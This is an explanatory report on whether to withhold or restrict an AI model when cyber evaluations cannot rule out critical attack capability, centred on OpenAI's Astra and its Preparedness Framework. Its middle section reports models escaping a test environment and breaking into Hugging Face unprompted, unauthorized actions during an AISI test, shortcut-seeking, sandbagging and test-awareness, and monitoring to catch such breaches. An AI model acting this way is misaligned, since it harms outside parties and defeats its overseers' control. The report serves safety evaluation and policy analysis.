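# Withholding or delaying an AI model when tests cannot rule out critical cyberattack capability

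## Cyberattack capability, evaluations and the ways to release a model

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, test each new model before release for abilities that could enable severe harm, such as breaking into computer systems. They call these tests dangerous-capability evaluations. Sometimes a model performs too well for its developer to call it harmless, but nobody has seen it do what the developer fears. The developer must then decide whether to release the finished or nearly finished model anyway, keep testing it, withhold it or offer it in a limited form.

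OpenAI faced this choice in August 2026 with its Astra model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said after internal tests that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities. "Critical" is the top danger level in OpenAI's safety policy. The company expanded its testing and paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did reach the Critical level. OpenAI released Astra two days later, but limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

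### How an attack proceeds, and why defenders need the same skills

An attack on a computer system usually starts from a flaw, which may be a mistake in a program or in how it was set up. The attacker finds a flaw, or learns of one that others have found, and then builds an exploit, which is code or a technique that uses the flaw to make the system do what its owner does not allow. A single exploit is seldom enough. It may give access to only one machine, with the limited rights of an ordinary user. From there the attacker looks for further weaknesses, gains more rights and moves through the network towards the data or equipment that matters.

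A zero-day is a flaw that is still unknown to the people who could fix it. Zero-days are valuable to attackers because no update exists to close them, so even a careful owner is exposed. A hardened target is a system with strong, up-to-date defences, often in several layers. An attacker may need to combine several exploits to get through.

Defenders do much of the same work. They search their own systems for flaws and often build an exploit to find out whether a flaw is serious. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had several frontier models look for weaknesses in a computing system with many users. For less than £150, one model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other people's data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

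The overlap between defensive and offensive ability is clearest in GPT-6 Cyber, a model OpenAI built for security work. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's developer, classed as high severity. The model also helped them develop working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI reported critical findings to Linux's maintainers, along with proposed fixes, but an attacker could have kept any of those 588 flaws secret and used them. Because defenders and attackers rely on the same skill, a developer cannot simply remove a model's dangerous cyber ability and leave its useful ability intact.

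### What the tests can and cannot show

Cyber evaluations range from cheap, artificial exercises that a computer can mark to long searches for vulnerabilities in real software, supervised by specialists. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), relies on automated tests for every model it covers and adds "deep dives", such as expert assessments, where the automated results need checking.

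The simplest format is capture the flag. The tester hides a piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately weak system, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. AISI sorts its puzzles by difficulty, and no model could complete the expert ones before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at these, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A model that fails the easy puzzles, even after testers have tried hard to get the best out of it, is unlikely to manage a real attack, so for some years the format was useful for reassurance. Success doesn't show that a model can carry out a real attack, because the puzzles test skills one at a time and a real attack combines dozens of steps.

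Puzzles also stop being useful once models can solve nearly all of them, which is why OpenAI retired its internal capture-the-flag set before rating Astra. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can no longer calculate how long a task they can handle. The cap keeps models comparable over the years, but the results understate what an attacker who used more tokens could get from them.

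Other benchmarks use real software flaws that engineers have already found and fixed. ExploitBench contains 41 such flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit for each. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, reports that Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest effort setting tested. OpenAI doubted this result because old flaws are public knowledge and may have appeared in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded with a different published flaw that it recalled from memory.

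OpenAI therefore assembled 20 newer V8 flaws, all disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days during the test. These results are far better evidence of skill than the perfect score. But this type of benchmark gives the model a flaw at the start, so it mainly measures how well the model builds exploits and provides little evidence of how well it finds flaws. V8 alone also lacks some of the protections of a complete browser.

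Simulated networks, called cyber ranges, come closer to a whole operation. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It could not complete "Cooling Tower", a range that imitates industrial equipment, but AISI cautioned against reading much into the failure because the model had got stuck in the part of the exercise that involves ordinary office computers. That caution proved justified when a later version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models and found that performance kept rising with the computing power available to them, with no plateau.

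In these ranges, the attacking model starts with a foothold inside the network, faces no active defenders and is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but did not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

To find out whether a model has critical cyberattack capability, testers have to run it against current, well-defended software and see whether it finds vulnerabilities that nobody knew about. OpenAI did this with Astra in a laboratory. Its specialists monitored safety and checked the results, but did not give the model ideas or steer it. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser. The specialists then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours.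 It also went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

A success like this is hard to dispute, because the model has carried out the dangerous act itself, under supervision. A failure would be much weaker evidence, because such searches take scarce experts and many hours, and cover only a few chosen targets. The choice of targets can also affect how dangerous a model appears. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This need not conflict with OpenAI's result, since the testers used different exercises and "hardened" has no agreed measure. Still, Irregular's result alone would make Astra seem a good deal less dangerous than OpenAI's alone would.

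### Malicious users and unauthorized action

Most of these tests measure what a model could do for a person with bad intentions. A model can also cause harm when nobody has asked it to, for instance by breaking into a system to complete its assigned task. Developers call a model misaligned when it acts against its developer's or user's intentions in this way.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during cyber evaluations that OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* stresses that nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the intrusion only a week later. The journalist Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorized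 actions during an AISI cybersecurity test. A developer that runs more tests to resolve its doubts about a model therefore also takes a risk, which grows with the model's cyberattack capability.

Safeguards are the measures that prevent either sort of harm, and they differ for each. Against malicious users, a developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, watches for suspicious use, bans offenders and checks who its customers are. All of these measures can fail. On OpenAI's set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Further filters are used to catch what the model lets through. An attacker can also split a job into harmless-looking pieces or steal a trusted customer's account.

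Checking customers does not help when the model itself oversteps. To address that risk, the developer needs a model that stays within its task, an environment that limits what it can reach, and monitoring that can stop it quickly. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes automated monitors that alert staff when a model appears to breach a critical security boundary. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored work uses.

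OpenAI also built a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, with very hard tasks and a tempting but forbidden shortcut through the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried the shortcut in 56% of runs and Astra in none, but OpenAI later added to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

Withholding a model from the public keeps malicious customers from using it, but the company's own staff and test systems may still run it every day.

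### The options, from stopping training to publishing the weights

A developer that cannot rule out critical cyberattack capability can choose from a range of measures and can combine them. The measures differ most in what the developer can undo if the choice proves wrong.

| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer can reverse | What it cannot reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop training | Staff, in existing versions | The halt itself | The lost time |
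| Pause internal use | Nobody, or a few approved projects | The pause, one project at a time | Anything the model did earlier |
| Withhold release | Staff and invited testers | The decision, at any moment | A theft of the model |
| Restrict access to vetted users | Approved people and organizations | Each user's access | Flaws and exploits that users already have |
| Release with some functions blocked | The public, without those functions | The blocks, in either direction | Harmful answers that got past the blocks |
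| Release fully | The public, through the developer's service | The service and its rules | Past answers, and rival models trained on them |
| Publish the weights | Anyone, on their own machines | Nothing for copies already downloaded | The release |

Pausing training can reduce risk even when a model is almost finished, because developers train current models partly by letting them run code and use tools, which can give a model the opportunity to break out. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Anthropic announced a delay without such an incident. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put off the start of training for its next model from November to January, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports.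 He called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Pausing training is the most reversible option, but it can weaken a company's position against its rivals.

A pause in internal use can be just as brief. OpenAI let Astra projects resume one by one as each met the new security rules. Internal use can also end permanently. Fortune reported that OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key part in the Hugging Face break-in, though this did nothing about the break-in itself.

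A developer can also finish a model and restrict who gets it. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models and is building systems to protect the models it holds from theft. It had earlier offered Mythos Preview only to selected organizations for defensive work. OpenAI likewise gave GPT-6 Cyber to a few vetted customers first. With Astra, it combined a public version that refuses advanced cyber work with fuller access for a small group. OpenAI warned that its checks might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious link to security.

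All of these arrangements depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. A model's weights are the internal settings, fixed in training, that determine how it responds. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download, alter and run the model without supervision. Ding and Anderson explain in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that this freedom makes these open-weight models attractive to hackers. They report that the Chinese company Alibaba withheld the weights of the latest edition of its flagship model, Qwen.

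Tencent, also Chinese, released its Hy4 model openly but first limited its training data. According to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, the company removed material on building exploits and on penetration testing, the practice of attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The resulting gap in training is present in every copy of the model, whereas a filter on the developer's servers is not. However, the gap also makes the model less useful to defenders, who do penetration testing, and a capable user may be able to fill it by training the model further. For that reason, under the *Preparedness Framework*, publishing an existing model's weights can require a fresh assessment, and further training is an example of what testers should try when OpenAI intends to publish.

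## Ruling a capability out and failing to rule it out

What a developer can justify doing with a model depends on what tests have established. Testers have shown a capability if they saw the model do the dangerous thing and checked that the success was real. They have ruled it out if they tried so hard, with such good methods, that the model's failure makes the capability very unlikely. Often they have done neither, and the developer then says that it "cannot rule out" the capability. This means that the evidence is too weak to conclude that the capability is absent, not that testers found it. The phrase applies to a model that failed every test if the tests were poor, and to a model that passed every test if none of them came close to a real attack.

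OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group that reviews evaluation results and advises the company's leadership, can find that a model has crossed a capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research. A capability threshold is a level of ability, which the company defines in advance, at which stronger protections become mandatory. Anthropic had expected clearer answers than it got. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which models had plainly approached the company's thresholds but nobody could establish whether they had passed them. As a precaution, Anthropic treated such models, including Claude Opus 4 in 2025, as if they had passed the threshold.

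### Why one success can outweigh many failures

One successful attack is enough to show that a model can break into a certain browser, provided that somebody verifies the attack, as OpenAI's specialists did with Astra's. This holds even if the model fails on other days or against other targets. To show that the model cannot do it, testers would have to cover every combination of prompt, tool, budget and line of attack that a capable attacker might try, and each failed run covers only one.

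However, a success proves only that the model can do what the task required. OpenAI defines Critical cyber capability partly as the ability to develop working zero-day exploits in many hardened, critical systems without human help. A single exploit therefore proves a worrying skill but doesn't settle whether the model meets the threshold.

Failures can at least put a ceiling on how often a model succeeds. Suppose that a model makes *n* independent attempts at a task and fails every time. If its true chance of success per attempt is *p*, the probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a run of failures would have only a 5% chance of happening:

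(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The bound is about 26% for 10 attempts and about 3% for 100. Success rates above the bound are hard to reconcile with the result, but any lower rate remains possible.

An attacker can try more than once. At a 3% success rate per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. A hundred clean test runs are thus compatible with a model that would almost certainly succeed for an attacker who makes 100 attempts. To show with the same confidence that this attacker's chance is at most 5%, testers would need about 5,800 clean runs. For short automated exercises, this is expensive but possible. For searches like Astra's 29-hour attack on a browser, it would take about 19 years of running time, though testers could run many searches at once.

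The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, but real test runs often share the same instructions, tools and blind spots. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a standard correction. If a test contains 25 variants of each prompt, and results for variants of the same prompt have a correlation of only 0.1, the effective sample is about 29% of the nominal one. A hundred runs without a success would then exclude only success rates above roughly 10%. Kaur also warns against counting every step of an expert's attack as a separate trial, because a hundred attempts that are each informed by the last amount to one trial.

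A model's failure on a capability test is still some evidence that it lacks the capability. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts that draws no harmful answers, and calculates how much this should shift belief from a suspected rate of harmful answers towards half that rate. If the suspected rate is 1%, the clean result cuts the odds of that rate, relative to half of it, by a factor of about 14. If it is 0.1%, the odds fall by about a quarter, and at 0.01% they hardly change. Clean results are therefore good evidence against things that would have happened often, but a critical cyberattack capability could be dangerous even if the model succeeded only rarely.

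### From a test result to a probability

How far a result should change a developer's mind also depends on what it had reason to believe beforehand. The numbers in this example are purely illustrative. Suppose that 20% of models like the one under test have the capability, and that the test wrongly flags 10% of the models that lack it. Bayes' rule gives the probability that remains after a negative result:

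P(capable | negative) = 0.2 × (1 − *d*) / [0.2 × (1 − *d*) + 0.8 × 0.9]

Here *d* is the share of capable models that the test detects. For example, if 200 of 1,000 models have the capability, a test that detects 70% of them misses 60. If it also correctly clears 720 of the other 800, it clears 780 models in total, and the chance that a cleared model has the capability is 60 in 780, or 7.7%. If the test instead detects 95% of the capable models, it misses only 10, and the chance falls to 1.4%.

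Changing the rate of false alarms has a very different effect:

| Capable models detected | Other models wrongly flagged | Probability of capability after a negative result | Probability after a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 7.7% | 64% |
| 95% | 10% | 1.4% | 70% |
| 70% | 1% | 7.0% | 95% |
| 70% | 30% | 9.7% | 37% |

Specialists who check each apparent success can cut the false alarm rate from 10% to 1%. That makes a positive result close to conclusive, but it only lowers the probability that a model has the capability after a negative result from 7.7% to 7.0%. Lowering that probability much further requires a test that is more likely to detect the capability. A developer whose previous model came close to the threshold might sensibly start from a 50% probability that the new model has the capability. A negative result from the test with a 70% detection rate and a 10%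 false alarm rate would then leave a probability of 25%.

In practice, developers do not start with a known detection rate. Kaur proposes using a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability, to measure how often the testers' method finds it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the rate. Testers have no true reference model for a capability that no earlier model has had. They can try their method on weaker skills, or on flaws that human experts have found, but must then assume that it works equally well on the new capability.

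### What weakens a negative result

The most common reason for missing a capability is poor elicitation. Elicitation means using prompts, tools, time and training to draw out a model's full ability in a test, and the elicitation gap is the ability that testers failed to draw out. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, a claim about a model that leaves out elicitation is only a claim about one testing configuration. The paper cites work by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which changing the elicitation affected performance on certain tasks much more than changing the model version did.

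Researchers have measured the effect of computing budgets especially well. Extra budget rarely helped earlier models, because they lost track of long tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models released around November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt on its private tasks, while Irregular allowed 1,000 turns on its own tasks. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run cost around $10. Each doubling of the tokens raised the success rate by roughly the same absolute amount, so the last improvements are by far the most expensive.

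In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which using more tokens stops improving results. They used AISI's results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens for each. Models received feedback on whether each submission had succeeded, much as an attacker can see whether an exploit works. All ten models were still improving at the token limit, by at least one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

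The token budget can change a test's conclusion. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that when the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of tasks that leading models complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours of skilled human work to 14. No model finished The Last Ones on less than 30 million tokens. A tester with a limit of 10 million could therefore have run the exercise a thousand times, seen no success, and calculated an upper bound of 0.3% on the success rate. The bound would be correct for that limit, but it couldn't be used to judge what an attacker with a larger budget could do.

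More computing power does not always reveal more ability. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a much larger budget brought one model only negligible gains on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks. When testers keep raising the budget and the score stays flat, they have better evidence that the model lacks the ability than if they had stopped at one arbitrary limit. McFadyen and colleagues caution that a time limit or badly chosen tools can also keep the score flat, so the result still depends on the rest of the set-up.

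The tasks can be too easy or too hard. A model that fails a task much harder than a real attack may still manage the attack. Failure on an easy task is more reassuring, but the strongest models solve nearly every task in the easy benchmarks. The forum essay *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved almost 100% of Cybench when allowed 30 tries at each task, and that Anthropic said current benchmarks could no longer track its models' progress in cyber skills. Even with its cap on tokens, AISI could set only a very loose upper limit on what Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 can do, because the models solved nearly all of its longest tasks, which take a human up to 12 hours.

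When a model saturates the available tests, its developer has to rely on judgement. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines how Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. Most of the relevant tests were saturated, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. This case concerned research capability, but a team testing for cyberattack capability has the same difficulty when its benchmarks are saturated. In its risk report on the model, Anthropic avoided part of this difficulty by meeting the stricter reporting standard anyway, so that it would not depend on "difficult and subjective assessments" of capability.

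A negative result can also go out of date as people improve the software that connects a model to tools, and attackers may hold data that the testers lack. OpenAI therefore treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use, and reassesses its evaluations as techniques improve. This principle is in some tension with OpenAI's procedure, which lets the Safety Advisory Group conclude that a model lacks High or Critical capability when the model's automated scores stay below set levels. The procedure is defensible only if OpenAI sets those levels low enough to leave a margin for whatever its testers missed.

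Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that outside testers often get too little time, information and access to the model, and that wider access would reduce false negatives. Developers usually keep the version without safeguards to themselves. A model with safeguards may refuse questions it could answer, so *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), which had only the public versions of several models to test, could establish only a lower bound on the models' underlying knowledge of dangerous chemistry.

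Lastly, a model may recognize that it is being tested and act differently, or may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Either would make the true detection rate lower than the one measured on a cooperative reference model. There is some evidence that recognizing a test affects behaviour. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* describes an experiment in which Anthropic reduced the model's awareness of being tested and saw modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, though this does not show that the model concealed any ability. If a model does sandbag, OpenAI's policy is to find an elicitation method that overcomes it or to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's capability.

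### When a positive result misleads

Contamination, the presence of a test's tasks or answers in a model's training data, weakens a positive result. OpenAI doubted Astra's perfect score on old browser flaws for this reason. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, holds that no one can read a score as capability until evaluators report where their questions came from and whether models may have seen them. In the illustrative table, if contamination raised the false alarm rate to 30%, the probability that a model with a positive result has the capability would be only 37%.

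In cyber testing, whether a model has already read about a flaw matters more for some claims than for others. Reproducing a published exploit does not show that a model can discover flaws, but the exploit may still work against systems that have not been updated. A zero-day that specialists have verified is strong evidence that the model can discover flaws, because the model cannot have read about it.

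### Inability arguments in safety cases

Engineers in other dangerous industries write safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given purpose in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces their formal introduction in the United Kingdom to the nuclear industry in 1965. A developer can base a safety case for an AI model on an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it is too weak to do serious damage, even without safeguards.

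*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out five conditions that an inability argument must meet. The testers must be about as good as real users at thinking of ways to cause harm. Their tasks must represent those ways well enough that a model that fails the tasks would also fail to cause the harm. The model must fail even after additional training on the tasks, and that training must reliably bring out its ability. It must also remain incapable for as long as it is in use. If each condition had an independent 90% chance of holding, all five would hold only 59% of the time. The figure is illustrative, but it shows how an inability argument can be doubtful even when each part looks sound.

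In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) apply the method to cyberattacks. They divide the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into scenarios, each with an attacker, a type of attack and a target. The developer starts with the easiest scenario that could do serious harm. In their example, a "technical non-expert", less skilled than a cybersecurity apprentice, uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. They reason that if the model cannot raise that person to the apprentice's level, harder scenarios are unlikely to be a concern. The developer then chooses tasks that resemble the scenario, measures how people at each skill level perform on them, and compares the model's results with theirs.

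The template also lists ways the argument could fail. Evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks that the model does badly. Scores on separate tasks may not show what the model can do when it combines skills. A hostile state may train the model on a private collection of vulnerabilities that its developer has never seen. Goemans and colleagues recommend cautious thresholds because tests can miss ability, so that a model somewhat stronger than its tests suggested is still not dangerous.

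This margin disappears as models improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would argue that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, and that later ones would have to argue that safeguards keep such capabilities from causing unacceptable harm. A developer that cannot rule out Critical capability can no longer make the first argument and may not yet have safeguards strong enough to support the second.

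### Who should have to prove what

People who accept this evidence still disagree about what to do when a model has not been shown to be either dangerous or safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, contrasts two positions. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil argue that developers should have to provide affirmative evidence of safety, as companies in other high-risk sectors do. According to the review, Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove that a model is dangerous. He adds that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer questions about biology without being able to help an amateur make a weapon.

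The main objection to requiring proof of safety is that nobody can prove a capability is absent, because testers could always try another prompt, a better tool or a larger budget. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledged that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Critics say a law requiring tests to do so would block every capable model, including those defenders need to find flaws before attackers do.

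Supporters of the requirement can answer that a developer would only have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, not prove that there is none. Nuclear operators make this argument for a particular plant under particular conditions, and a developer could do the same for a model that it offers only to vetted users. Supporters can also point out that if developers may release any model that nobody has shown to be dangerous, they have a reason to test less, because testing could produce evidence that they would have to explain.

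Critics can fairly reply to the nuclear comparison that engineers know far more about how reactors fail than anyone knows about how frontier models fail. Goemans and colleagues themselves chose a qualitative standard because they thought nobody could yet evaluate a numerical one reliably. A regulator would have to decide what "acceptable" means with little evidence, and could use that freedom to block nearly any release. Supporters can respond that a developer that releases the model makes the same judgement with the same poor evidence, on behalf of people who had no say in it.

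Part of the dispute is over how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to delay a harmless one, so people who interpret a negative test result the same way can still disagree about release. Under Kaur's rule, if the first mistake would be *L* times as bad as the second, the developer should release the model only when the odds that it is dangerous are no higher than 1 to *L*. In the illustrative example, those odds were 1 to 12 after a negative result from the 70% test and 1 to 72 after one from the 95% test. Someone who thinks a mistaken release is 10 times as bad as a needless delay would release the model after either result. Someone who thinks it is 50 times as bad would release only after the result from the 95% test, and someone who thinks it is 100 times as bad would not release after either.

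The critics are right that requiring developers to prove that a capability is absent would block every release. Their objection is much weaker against requiring developers to state how likely their tests were to find the capability, how likely it is that the model has it anyway, and how much worse they considered missing it than delaying a safe model. This would be hard to do for the most dangerous abilities, where testers lack reference models and the benchmarks are saturated. It would also show whose losses the developer had counted, since a delay mostly hurts the company, while the victims of a cyberattack may be anywhere. Under OpenAI's own rule, if a model appears likely to cross a threshold, the company is supposed to start work on the safeguards before it has made a formal finding.

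## Who decides, and what company policies and laws require

American law does not require an official to approve an AI model before its release. The developer tests the model, interprets the results under a policy it wrote, and decides whether to release it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have all published such policies. California and New York have since passed laws that require large developers to have a policy and follow it. The European Union can also demand that a developer take a model off the EU market.

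### From test scores to a decision at OpenAI

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, covers only severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company tracks abilities in three areas that could lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and speeding up AI research. It tests every frontier model it plans to release. It also tests systems meant only for its staff if those systems can act on their own through tools and are a substantial advance on earlier ones. When forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before it is finished, OpenAI is supposed to test an intermediate version.

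The procedure begins with automated tests. For each test, OpenAI chooses in advance an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical. The tests measure stand-ins for the dangerous ability, so reaching the threshold doesn't prove that the model has it. Testers use the model's strongest settings, the best available tools and a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. They then send the Safety Advisory Group a Capabilities Report containing the scores and anything that affects how far to trust them.

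The group considers all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. If it finds that the model has crossed a threshold, it recommends the safeguards for that threshold. If the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, it may find that the model has not crossed a threshold and recommend no further action. If it needs more evidence, it can ask for in-depth investigations, including tests by an outside organization.

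When a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI then prepares a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, and the evidence that those safeguards work. For example, if the danger is that a criminal uses the model to attack a power company, OpenAI could argue that the model will refuse to help even if the criminal tries a jailbreak, that monitors will catch the criminal in time, or that only trustworthy customers will have access. The report must also assess the remaining risk.

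The Safety Advisory Group reviews this report too. It can recommend release, ask for further tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose better safeguards or different terms of release. OpenAI wants the group's proposals to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which favours restricting a model over withholding it.

OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on whether to release the model and accept the remaining risk. The advisory group's advice is not binding, and the leadership can decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster". The leadership also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms.

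Only the board has authority over the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require information, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The board, unlike the advisers, can therefore stop a release if it learns of the problem in time and is willing to overrule the chief executive.

### The High and Critical thresholds for cyberattacks

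A model reaches either threshold if it meets one of two alternative conditions:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| First condition | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | With tools but no human intervention, the model finds zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems and builds working exploits |
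| Alternative condition | It removes them by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in real operations | Given only a broad goal, the model devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish |
| The danger | Many more attacks of familiar kinds, which could tip the balance against defenders | A catastrophe caused by a single actor, for example through military or industrial systems |
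| What OpenAI requires | Security controls, safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

A model at the High level lets attackers do more of what they already do, because they no longer need a skilled person for every step. Critical capability would create a new kind of threat, because a lone attacker could break into systems that only the best-equipped teams can breach today. OpenAI also lists its own infrastructure among the possible targets. A model that could get past the company's monitoring would weaken the company's protection against every other risk, and OpenAI mentions this danger already at the High level.

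The definitions leave a lot to judgement. OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many" or how strong a target's defences must be to make it "hardened". Experts might disagree about whether a model that broke into three of ten well-defended systems meets the first condition for Critical. They could also disagree about how much human help a model may receive. The definition refers to attacks "without human intervention". When OpenAI rated Astra Critical, it described the model as able to work without a person guiding each step. That may mean the same thing, but it could also cover a model that needs occasional help.

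### Where "cannot rule out" fits

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, the company had reached its conclusion about Astra the night before, based on expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days.

The *Preparedness Framework* describes three findings, and "cannot rule out" is not one of them. The closest is a request for deep dives, and OpenAI did continue testing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI called its assessment preliminary and had not classified Astra as a Critical model. The list of findings may not be complete, because OpenAI writes that the group's next steps "can include" them. But the company gives no general rule for how to treat a model while the group waits for more evidence. A public release would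 ordinarily wait for the group's review, but staff could be using the model and training it further in the meantime.

Two other rules partly fill this gap. The first requires the company to start work on safeguards early when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold. But the company only has to start the work, and "likely" is harder to meet than "not ruled out". If a model has a one in ten chance of having a capability, the capability is unlikely but has not been ruled out.

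The other rule requires additional safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical capability, even if the company never plans to release them. This is stricter because OpenAI needs actual safeguards, not just a plan for them. The rule still depends on a forecast, and OpenAI does not say how probable Critical capability must be before it applies.

OpenAI has sometimes been more cautious than these rules require. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, reports that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence of the capability. OpenAI gives this as an example of a safety margin but does not promise to do the same every time.

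Help Net Security reports that OpenAI was following the approach it adopted in 2025, when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology. But the two situations differ, because a company that treats a model as High can still release it once the safeguards are ready. If OpenAI had treated Astra as Critical from August 7, its policy would have required it to halt development. It paused only the Astra work that did not meet its stricter security requirements.

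### The instruction to halt development

The halt is the strongest measure in the *Preparedness Framework*, but its scope is unclear because OpenAI does not define "further development". The term could cover only the training of the model in question, or also its internal use and the training of its successors.

It is also unclear what would end the halt. Read literally, the 2025 version allows OpenAI to resume once it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, even if it has not built them. A separate rule requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, so a written plan alone would not be enough. But the 2025 version contains no Critical standard. Its detailed examples of safeguards are for High models, and it does not require anyone outside OpenAI to approve the standard the company eventually writes.

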